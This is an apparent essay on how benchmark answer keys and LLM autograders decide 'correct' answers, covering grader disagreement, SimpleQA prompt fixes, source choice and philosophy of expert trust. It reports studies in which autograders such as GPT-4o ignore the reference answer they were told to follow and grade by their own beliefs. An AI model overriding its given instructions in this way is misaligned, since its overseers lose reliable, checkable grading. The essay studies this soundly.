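| *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* | 96 to 98 | 92.7% | 92.9% and 90.6% | |
| *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* | 4,160 | | | 98.2% |
| *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* | 610,500 | | | 91.8% |

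Autograders agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, so replacing a person with an autograder adds little disagreement on typical responses. The rows are hard to compare because their questions and rules differ. Agreement also varies within a benchmark. Under the Strict rules, Vu and colleagues' two raters agreed on all 50 responses to questions with valid premises, but on only 92% of responses to questions with false premises.

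A single question can cause much of the disagreement, and in the study of long conversations, one question accounted for five disagreements. The model reported that it had found nothing relevant, then gave general advice that happened to include the reference answer. The autograder accepted this under the benchmark's rules. Accepting it makes sense if the goal is to check whether the response contains the answer, but not if the goal is to check whether the model remembered the conversation.

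High agreement between two autograders is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because both can make the same mistake. They were trained on much of the same text and often use nearly the same prompt.

### Responses that split the autograder

An autograder can also give the same response different grades on different runs. Haas and colleagues used this to find weaknesses in SimpleQA's grading prompt. They collected responses from several models and had the autograder grade each response ten times, on a setting that makes its output much more random than usual. They then read the responses with the most divided grades and found four recurring patterns.

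**Extra information or a correction.** One question asks who was governor of Assam, India, from 16 February to 27 May 1949. A model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he served until May 1950, which conflicts with the question's dates.

**An approximate number.** By 1913, the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour, according to the reference answer. A model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour.

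Some responses claim that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find. When asked for the full name of a Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán, a model responded that it could find no such player in the major databases and asked for more details.

**A soft refusal or pushback.** This includes the response that *Severance* never gives the number of years Burt worked in his department.

The researchers changed the prompt to deal with each pattern. The autograder now grades only the part of a response that directly answers the question, and ignores extra information that doesn't contradict the reference answer. The response about Assam therefore counts as correct, whether or not its correction is right. The prompt also has more examples of ways to decline a question, so that the autograder consistently marks such responses as not attempted. Failing to find any information about Obama's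 children counts as not attempted, but flatly stating that he has none counts as incorrect.

For numbers, Haas and colleagues replaced a general rule with the ranges now stored in the answer key. The old rule required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. In one example, the reference answer was 120k, so 115k and 124k were correct because both round to 120k, and 113k was incorrect. Another example in the old prompt contradicted this rule by accepting a height of 1.75 metres when the reference answer was 1.73. For the same examples, the new prompt gives ranges of 118k to 122k and 1.72 to 1.74 metres, so 115k, 124k and 1.75 would now be incorrect. The ranges made grading more lenient overall, but stricter in cases like these.

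The new rules make grades more predictable but not always fairer. Cannon's 180 stars an hour would probably still be graded incorrect, because Haas and colleagues generally allow a margin of about 1% for numbers of that size. If "three a minute" and "200 an hour" are both rough descriptions of the same speed, the model's answer was correct in substance. And if *Severance* never gives the number, the answer that pointed this out deserved credit, but the best grade it is likely to get is "not attempted".

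The test also doesn't show how common such responses are, because Haas and colleagues looked for the most divided grades and used an unusually random setting. They don't report how often the autograder still gives divided grades with the new prompt.

### When the autograder overrides the key

All these rules assume that the autograder follows the reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing reference answers with wrong ones. They took questions from four datasets, including Natural Questions, FreshQA and the science dataset SciQ. The wrong answer was either an answer of the same type from another question (a random swap) or a mistake that a person might make, written by GPT-5 (a plausible swap).

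They then had GPT-4o write two responses, one matching the original reference answer and one matching the wrong reference answer. An autograder that follows its instructions should accept whichever response matches the reference answer it receives. The researchers tested 13 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, using SimpleQA's prompt.

For example, the reference answer for the main enemy of Mowgli, the boy in *The Jungle Book*, was changed from the tiger Shere Khan to Bing Russell, an American actor. The response also named Bing Russell, so it matched. GPT-4o reasoned that the right answer was Shere Khan and that the response repeated the reference answer's error, so it marked the response as incorrect.

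With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell by 48.7 points, from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell by 59.8 points. Plausible swaps caused smaller drops, of 8.4 to 22.0 points for GPT-4o, depending on the dataset. Plausible swaps better represent the errors in real benchmarks, where a wrong reference answer is usually a nearby date or a related person.

The autograder's own beliefs appear to be the cause. When the researchers chose a replacement that matched the answer the autograder would have given, its accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy also dropped less for facts that change quickly, about which the models probably had weaker beliefs.

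Lee and colleagues tried several instructions on GPT-4o. These are the drops in accuracy, in points, for two of the datasets:

| Instructions | Natural Questions, random | Natural Questions, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA's prompt | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Use only the reference answer, not your own knowledge | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Examples with swapped reference answers | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
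| Explain your reasoning first | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reason several times and take the majority | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

A direct instruction helped in every case but didn't solve the problem. Reasoning improved grading for plausible errors but worsened it for most of the absurd ones, apparently because it let the model argue against the key. Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations from cases where reasoning had turned a right grade into a wrong one, and GPT-4o explicitly overruled the reference answer in all of them.

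The researchers conclude that larger models don't fix this, which is true within the model families they compared. But models trained to reason before answering did far better. On Natural Questions with random swaps, the ordinary version of Qwen3 30B lost 28.9 points and its reasoning version lost 7.2. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. Current autograders that reason first probably follow the key well, but many published scores come from older ones. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the autograder for SimpleQA Verified, and the same version lost 4.4 to 16.4 points with plausible swaps.

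Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found the same leaning in GPT-4o in *Task Matters*, a study of conflicts between what a model reads and what it learned in training. They gave models passages containing false claims and had GPT-4o grade the answers. Its agreement with people was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between people. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 50 examples.

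In one case, the reference answer to whether you can treat a toothache at home was "Yes". The response agreed, but repeated a passage's advice to polish the tooth with sandpaper and apply motor oil. GPT-4o marked the response as incorrect because the advice was harmful. Many people would sympathise with that grade, but GPT-4o had been asked only whether the response matched the reference answer.

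Other designers have tried to prevent this in their prompts. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested models on simple problems and told its GPT-4o autograder, in capital letters, not to question the reference answer. Without this instruction, the autograder disputed the problem instead of grading the response. *MedBrowseComp* (2025) borrowed most of its prompt from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The prompt forbids the autograder to solve the problem or argue for a different answer.

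### Whether a disobedient grader gets closer to the truth

An autograder that ignores a wrong reference answer may grade more fairly than one that follows it. This matters because some answer keys contain many errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. If the autograder follows an instruction not to dispute the key, a model that solves one of those 16 problems correctly loses the point.

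*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) gives a milder example. The researchers checked 30 of an autograder's decisions and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference answer covered only one reading, probably who played the girl in the 2003 film. The model treated the question as being about the characters' names and responded that they have none. The autograder ignored the reference answer and accepted this response, which the researchers found hard to fault.

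However, an autograder that distrusts the key doesn't necessarily reward the truth. The results of Lee and colleagues show what happened to both kinds of response when the reference answer was wrong but plausible. These are the shares that each autograder marked as correct on Natural Questions:

| Autograder | Response repeats the wrong reference answer | Response gives the original answer |
|---|---|---|
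| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 3.0% |

An autograder that always followed the key would accept 100% of the responses that repeated the key's error and 0% of those that gave the original answer. One that always followed the truth would do the reverse. GPT-4o rejected more than a quarter of the responses that repeated the error but almost never gave credit for the original answer, so in many cases no response could have earned the point. Qwen2.5 72B often accepted both answers.

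The effect on a total score is small when few reference answers are wrong. If 30 of 1,000 are wrong and GPT-4.1 grades as it did in this test, a model that repeats all 30 errors would get credit for about 24, and a model that answers all 30 correctly would get credit for about two.

An autograder's own answers are also often less reliable than the key. GPT-4.1 correctly answered only 39.8% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified. If it compared its answers with the key, it would disagree on about 600 of the 1,000 questions. With 30 wrong reference answers, the key would be wrong in at most 5% of those disagreements. Overriding the key improves grading accuracy only if the key is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. A strong model that overrode the key only when it was very confident might meet that condition on the physics questions, where about a sixth of the reference answers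 are bad. GPT-4.1 is unlikely to meet it on obscure birth dates.

If an autograder relies on its own beliefs, its grading mistakes would also tend to favour models from the same family, which have probably learned many of the same errors.

A designer can use the autograder's knowledge without letting it change the grade. The autograder could follow the key and separately flag any reference answer that seems wrong. A person would then check the source, correct the key if necessary and regrade every model's responses. Hu and colleagues found outdated reference answers in a similar way. This takes more work than letting the autograder override the key, but other people can check the correction.

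The source doesn't fully decide the grade, because someone still has to compare the answer with the key. The source supplies the reference answer and the rules determine what counts as a match, but beliefs the autograder acquired in training can affect whether a matching response gets the point. Language models already favour some types of source when they help build a key, so they can influence the grade both before and after the key is finished. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 as the autograder could therefore change some grades even if the questions, sources and answer key stayed the same.

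## Whether choosing the source brings the grader's standards back in

A lookup seemed to make the grader's opinions unnecessary, but choosing the source may bring them back. A critic could set out the argument like this:

1. A grade compares a response with a reference answer.
2. The reference answer comes from one of several sources, which could have given different answers.
3. Whoever chooses one of these sources judges that it deserves belief or has the last word.
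4. That judgement applies standards that the question doesn't supply.
5. The grade therefore depends on those standards as well as on the facts.

The opening claim is hard to dispute. FActScore and SAFE retrieve evidence only after the model has responded, but they still compare the response with source material. An autograder that overrides the answer key is an exception, but it brings in the grader's beliefs even more directly. The argument's other steps have more interesting exceptions.

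### When the sources agree

The second step fails for questions such as the one about Michio Sugeno's award, where every serious source gives the same answer. Deciding which sources are serious takes a small judgement, because somebody has to exclude websites such as those that deny the Moon landings. But people who disagree about whether an encyclopedia is better than a newspaper usually exclude the same websites.

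A designer can measure how much the choice of source matters with a source-swap test. They write the answer key twice, once from source S and once from source T, and grade the same stored responses with each key.

Suppose sources S and T give different answers to 40 of 1,000 questions. On the other 960, model A gets 700 right and model B gets 710. On the 40 disputed questions, A matches S 30 times and T 5 times, while B matches S 5 times and T 30 times.

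| | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 undisputed questions | 700 | 710 | B by 10 |
| 40 disputed questions, graded with S | 30 | 5 | A by 25 |
| 40 disputed questions, graded with T | 5 | 30 | B by 25 |
| Total with S | 730 | 715 | A by 15 |
| Total with T | 705 | 740 | B by 35 |

The two keys differ on only 4% of the questions, and neither model's score moves by more than 2.5 points, but the winner changes.

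If a model's lead on the undisputed questions is larger than the number of disputed questions, it stays ahead whichever source the grader chooses. The lead shrinks most when the other model matches the chosen source on every disputed question and the leader matches it on none, which reduces the lead by one per disputed question. With 40 disputed questions, a lead of 41 shrinks to 1 at worst, and a lead of 40 shrinks to a tie. In the example, B led by only 10 on the undisputed questions.

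Readers usually see only the total score, which may already include up to *k* questions that a model gained from the choice of source, where *k* is the number of questions on which two reputable sources disagree. Switching sources could take those *k* questions from the leading model and give them to its rival, so a lead is safe only if it exceeds 2*k*. On SimpleQA Verified, DeepSeek V4 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 by 117 questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by nine. If the sources disagreed on 40 questions, a lead would have to exceed 80 to be safe, so switching couldn't reverse the first lead but might reverse the second.

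These are worst cases. If both models had matched S and T equally often, the swap would have left the gap between them unchanged. Changing the assessors at TREC-8 hardly affected the rankings, but a change of source is more likely to affect them because a model may have learned one source's version of the facts during training.

The test also misses errors that the two sources share. If T copied most of its dates from S, the keys will differ on very few questions and the ranking will look more secure than it is. Grokipedia, for example, would be a poor choice of T for a key based on Wikipedia.

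### Questions that name an authority

Some questions name the source that decides the answer, so the designer doesn't have to judge whom to believe. One example is "Which game did the Spiel des Jahres jury choose in 1995?"

A critic could answer that the designer chose to ask about that jury and not another. Philosophers have had a similar argument about science. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner reviewed the usual reasons for thinking that scientists rely on values, one of which was that they have to choose which problems to study. The usual reply was that this choice comes before the scientific work and is not part of the method for solving the problem. Rudner agreed that science involves value judgments, but he thought the usual reasons for saying so were much too weak.

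The reply also applies to benchmarks. A designer who asks about a German board game prize affects what the benchmark covers, but the designer's opinion of the prize has no effect on the answer.

However, most questions don't name an authority. When a SimpleQA question asks for Mohammed Racim's date of birth, the trainer has to decide which record to believe.

### Judging a source by its record

A defender of factual grading could accept that designers apply a standard but deny that it reflects their opinions. On this view, the only standard they need is how often a source has been right, which anyone can count.

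Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the best-known version of this idea. Alvin Goldman, an American philosopher, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each
- other experts' assessments of them, including their qualifications
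- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman suggests that track records may be the best of the five. He argues that a person who knows no astronomy can still find out which astronomer has been right, because a statement that a novice can't check at one time can be obvious at another. In 2000, only a specialist could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but on the day itself anyone in the street there will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, people who can't repair an air conditioner can tell when somebody else has repaired it.

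An expert who repeatedly gives such answers and turns out to be right probably isn't guessing, especially if there were thousands of possible answers. A novice who has identified a few experts this way can then put some trust in the people they trained and the colleagues they recommend.

Trainers are often novices in Goldman's sense. Few of SimpleQA's question writers can have been authorities on both Algerian painting and Colombian municipalities. But they could have checked a sample of birth dates from each of two encyclopedias against civil registers. People with very different politics would get the same counts, such as 98 matches out of 100 for one encyclopedia and 90 for the other.

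Counting the sources that agree is less reliable. Goldman uses probability theory to work out when a second source adds anything. Let *H* be a claim, such as a date of birth, and let *X* and *Y* stand for the fact that each of two sources makes that claim. Their combined weight as evidence is

P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*) × P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*).

The first fraction is the weight of *X* alone, and the second is what *Y* adds. If the second source always copies the first, it repeats the claim whether or not the claim is true, so both probabilities in the second fraction are 1 and *Y* adds nothing. A source that copies only 40% of the other's entries also adds nothing if it copies false entries as often as true ones, because 0.4 divided by 0.4 is also 1.

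For example, suppose only two dates are possible, they seem equally likely at first, and each source is right 90% of the time. One source has a weight of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, which makes its date 90% likely. If a second source did its own research and gives the same date, the combined weight is 9 × 9, or 81, which makes the date 98.8% likely. If the second source copied the first, the date stays 90% likely.

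A source's interests are often easier to discover than its track record. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is a good reason to ask who paid for a source before using it for a medical benchmark. But a designer can't infer from the gap which reports were wrong, since companies may also sponsor research on the drugs that look most promising.

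Goldman admits that novices often can't obtain an expert's track record. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to investigate two expert witnesses. A designer has more time but faces a related problem, because the easiest dates to check are those for which a good register survives. To apply the results to other dates, the designer has to assume that the encyclopedia is about as accurate where nobody can check it. That assumption may well be false for obscure people, and the designer can't tell whether it is from the question "When was Racim born?"

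Track records help even less with disputed names. No later event will show whether the water between Florida and Mexico is really the Gulf of America, so neither government can build a record of being right about it.

### Where the correct answers come from

Counting how often a source has been right requires correct answers to compare it with. A designer who takes these answers from civil registers is trusting the registers to be right. The designer could check the registers against church records, but would then be trusting the church records.

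Roderick Chisholm's *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982) describes its subject as one of the hardest problems in philosophy. Chisholm borrows Descartes's example of sorting good apples from bad ones. We already know the signs of a bad apple, but to sort beliefs we need a method, and some methods are bad. To find out whether a method is good, we have to see whether it picks out the good beliefs, which requires already knowing which those are.

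Chisholm distinguishes three responses, which correspond to different ways of building an answer key:

| Response | Starting point | What a benchmark designer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Methodism (no relation to the church) | A rule for recognising knowledge | Decide that registers outrank encyclopedias, then accept whatever answers follow |
| Particularism | Particular things that we know | Start with dates that nobody doubts, then rank the sources by how many they get right |
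| Scepticism | Neither | Refuse to write a key |

Designers mix the first two approaches. Google used a rule when it required a Wikipedia page for every question in FACTS Parametric. A trainer who trusts an article less because it gives Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29 reasons like a particularist.

Chisholm prefers particularism. He objects that methodists start from a sweeping rule without any reason for choosing it, and that the best-known rule, that all knowledge comes from sensations, would leave us knowing almost nothing. But he concedes that each of the three responses, including his own, begs the question against the other two.

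The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* surveys later philosophers' attempts to improve on this. Coherentists start with beliefs about particular facts and beliefs about methods, then adjust both until they fit together. A designer could do this by trusting a source less when it contradicts well-established dates, and by rechecking a date when an otherwise excellent source contradicts it. Nicholas Rescher proposed choosing a method, checking whether it achieves its purpose, and checking whether the results fit together. Critics object that coherentists assume their starting beliefs have some merit, and that Rescher assumes coherence is a sign of truth.

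Robert Amico argues that the problem disappears once we see that no answer could satisfy a sceptic. To his critics, this sounds like admitting the sceptic is right.

### How much harm the circle does

In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), the American philosopher William Alston asks what is wrong with arguing in this kind of circle, using eyesight and the other senses as his example. Suppose you believe that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and I check by looking. If I check many such beliefs and find that 97% were true, I seem to have good evidence that the senses are reliable. But I used my own senses to check every one. Photographs don't solve the problem, because somebody has to look at them.

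Alston calls the argument epistemically circular because, although its conclusion isn't one of its premises, nobody could accept those premises without already trusting the senses in practice. He argues that such an argument can still give a person good reason to believe that the senses are reliable, as long as people may trust what they see without first proving that they should. But it can't convince someone who really doubts the senses, because that person would also doubt the premises.

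Many philosophers find this too generous. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston himself later pointed out that the same kind of argument could support crystal balls. The article also describes Jonathan Vogel's example of a driver, Roxanne, who has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. Each time she reads the gauge, she believes the tank is as full as it indicates, and notes that the gauge and the tank agree. After enough readings, she concludes that the gauge is accurate.

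Evaluators can make Roxanne's mistake. If they take an answer key from Wikipedia and use it to test whether reading Wikipedia makes a model more accurate, part of the measured improvement will come from the key and the reading material sharing a source. The comparison of Wikipedia with state media on BorderLines had this weakness.

People commonly argue that a source is reliable, without simply trusting it, by pointing to its successful predictions or its agreement with independent sources. Alston considers both arguments as defences of the senses and finds the same circularity in each, because we have to use our senses to check whether a prediction came true or whether two observers agree.

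This objection has much less force against a choice of encyclopedia. Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability relies on that source. The senses are probably basic, but Wikipedia isn't. Someone can check its articles without consulting Wikipedia, by opening a register, watching a recording of a match or visiting a building. Some circularity remains because these checks rely on eyesight, memory and reasoning, but people who disagree about Wikipedia all rely on those anyway.

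Prediction is a good test for an almanac, which gives the times of eclipses in advance, so anyone can see if it is wrong. Encyclopedias mostly describe the past, but a checker can treat an entry as a prediction about what another document will contain. If an encyclopedia says Racim was born on June 24, 1896, a surviving register of births from that year should give the same date.

Independent agreement is useful because nobody has to decide in advance which source is better. Suppose two encyclopedias each get about 10% of birth dates wrong, with their mistakes spread evenly over 100 possible wrong dates. They will agree on the right date 81% of the time and on the same wrong date 0.01% of the time, so when they agree, they will be wrong about once in 8,000 cases. If there were only one plausible wrong date, that would rise to about once in 82. Real mistakes cluster, because people confuse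 births with baptisms and misread the same handwriting, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between. Someone also has to establish that the encyclopedias are independent.

S and T disagree on all 40 disputed questions in the source-swap test, so the designer can't rely on agreement there and would need a third independent source, or a record of how often S and T had matched the registers elsewhere. Anyone who still preferred T would then have to object to the registers or to how the designer drew the sample. Those objections are possible, but much narrower than a general preference for one encyclopedia.

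For ordinary dates and places, then, designers do apply a standard that the question doesn't supply, and most of their critics share that standard.

### How sure a designer has to be

The kind of standard matters too. One designer might publish a rule, before testing any model, that registers outrank encyclopedias and every answer needs two independent sources. Another might read each model's response and then pick whichever source seems more convincing. Both apply standards, but the second designer can more easily favour a model without noticing. Readers who reject the first designer's published rule can also write a different key and regrade the responses.

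A published rule still needs somebody to interpret it, as the voters did in the bet on Zelenskyy's suit.

A rule based only on evidence also doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. Rudner bases his own argument that scientists make value judgements on this point. No amount of evidence proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argues that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

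Statisticians make the same decision when they choose a significance level, which limits how often they will mistake chance for a real effect. Rudner quotes a textbook's statement that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels of 5%, 1% and 0.3%. The philosopher Heather Douglas has defended a similar view more recently. *Inductive Risk* quotes her advice that scientists weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

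A designer makes this kind of decision about every doubtful reference answer. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *g* the benefit of keeping a good question, and *w* the harm of storing a wrong answer. Keeping the question is worthwhile on average if

*pg* > (1 − *p*)*w*, which means *p* > *w* / (*w* + *g*).

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a good question does good, the designer has to be more than 90% sure. If it does 99 times as much harm, which might be reasonable for a test about drug doses, the designer has to be more than 99% sure. Further research on Racim's life can change *p*, but it won't help to set *w* or *g*.

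In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. He thought their job was to assign probabilities, which other people could then use to decide what to do. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The same probability might be high enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but too low for vaccinating children. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine, so we can't say how serious a mistake about it would be. A scientific law is relevant to even more decisions, and a mistake would have different consequences in each.

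Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and so has still made a value judgement. This is less convincing than his main argument, because people can be fairly confident of something without first accepting a claim about how confident they should be. Treating 94% as 95% is also usually a much smaller mistake than treating 95% as certain.

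If designers followed Jeffrey, their answer keys would contain probabilities. The entry for Racim might give June 24, 1896 a 95% probability and divide the rest among other dates. The benchmark's users could then decide for themselves how sure they needed to be before counting a response as wrong. A biographer would probably set a higher threshold than the maker of a quiz app.

SimpleQA instead stores one answer, or a range for some numbers in the cleaned version, so the same threshold applies to everyone who reads the score. As long as an answer key works this way, someone has accepted its answers for everyone else, and Rudner's argument applies. Jeffrey's reply is better understood as a proposal for a different kind of key, which would be more informative but harder to summarise in a single score.

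The effect on scores is probably small for most benchmarks. Any sensible threshold would accept Sugeno's award and exclude a date from an anonymous forum post. How serious an error would be matters only for the doubtful answers in between, but those are likely to include answers to many of the questions on which sources disagree.

Rudner thought science could still be objective, and would be more so if scientists stated precisely which value judgements they were making. A designer could follow this advice by publishing how sure the trainers had to be before they stored an answer.

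### Reporting agreement with a source

A designer could avoid the argument by not calling responses "correct" and reporting only whether they agree with a given source as of a given date. "Model A matched the November 2024 version of Wikipedia on 73% of the questions" is purely descriptive, so even people who distrust Wikipedia could check the count and accept it.

TREC-9, the 2000 edition of the American search contest, worked much like this. NIST's *TREC-9 Track Specifics* lists the collection the systems searched, which included articles from the Associated Press, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Financial Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*.

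NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation* states that assessors accepted an answer supported by the document that the system had cited, "even if document is wrong". The possible results under the strict form of scoring were:

| | The cited document supports the answer | The cited document doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is true | Correct | Not supported, which counts as wrong |
| The answer is false | Correct | Incorrect |

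Systems received full credit for repeating a newspaper's mistake but none for a true answer that cited an irrelevant article.

Grading answers against the newspapers in the collection, even when the newspapers were wrong, was sensible for a search contest. The organisers wanted to know whether a system could find what was in the collection, and a reporter's mistake wasn't the system's fault. It also spared the assessors from checking the newspapers' accuracy when they already had plenty to do. A single assessor judged all the answers to each question, about 309 on average.

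But the label "correct" made the results sound like more than agreement with the source. Voorhees (2000), in *Overview of the TREC-9 Question Answering Track*, reports that the best system, from Southern Methodist University, could answer about 65% of the questions, and the next best about 42%. Someone who reads only those figures will probably assume that the answers were true. If the *Los Angeles Times* had misprinted a date, a system that repeated it would still have agreed with the article. Calling that answer correct outside the contest would falsely imply that readers should believe the newspaper about the date.

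Developers have a strong incentive to add this claim. OpenAI and Google present their benchmarks as tests of factuality, and customers want to know whether a model makes things up. Customers would be less interested in hearing that the model usually agrees with pages trainers found in 2024.

The descriptive version also doesn't explain why anyone should care about the agreement score. A designer could measure agreement with a satirical newspaper just as precisely. People care about agreement with Wikipedia mainly because they think Wikipedia is usually right. Someone still has to judge whom to believe, but now the reader does it instead of the designer.

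Choosing a source doesn't always bring in the grader's standards. Google chose Wikipedia for FACTS Parametric because nearly every language model has trained on it. A researcher who wants to measure only how well models remember what they read could use Wikipedia for the same reason, without believing any of it. The score would measure memory, so the researcher shouldn't call it accuracy.

### Who should judge

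If a grade of "correct" includes a claim about whom to believe, it matters who gets to make that claim. *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on how to develop and govern AI systems that don't lie, treats this as a question about institutions as well as methods. It separately discusses how to evaluate whether a statement is truthful and which institutions could enforce a standard of truthfulness.

The paper proposes a standard under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that a system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. This is more forgiving than an ordinary answer key, because a model that repeated a mistake found in every available source might not be negligent. The standard still faces Rudner's problem, because someone has to decide what likelihood of falsehood is unacceptable.

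The paper considers institutions that would evaluate AI systems before and after their release, and warns that political interests could capture them and use them for censorship or propaganda. A captured evaluator could do this without falsifying any grades, by choosing a source that always supports the government, publishing that choice in advance and applying it consistently to every model.

Publication and consistency are therefore not enough if there is only one evaluator. Several evaluators with different political sympathies could write separate answer keys for the same questions. Anyone could then run the source-swap test on those keys, count the answers on which the keys differ, and check whether a model's lead depends on which key is used.
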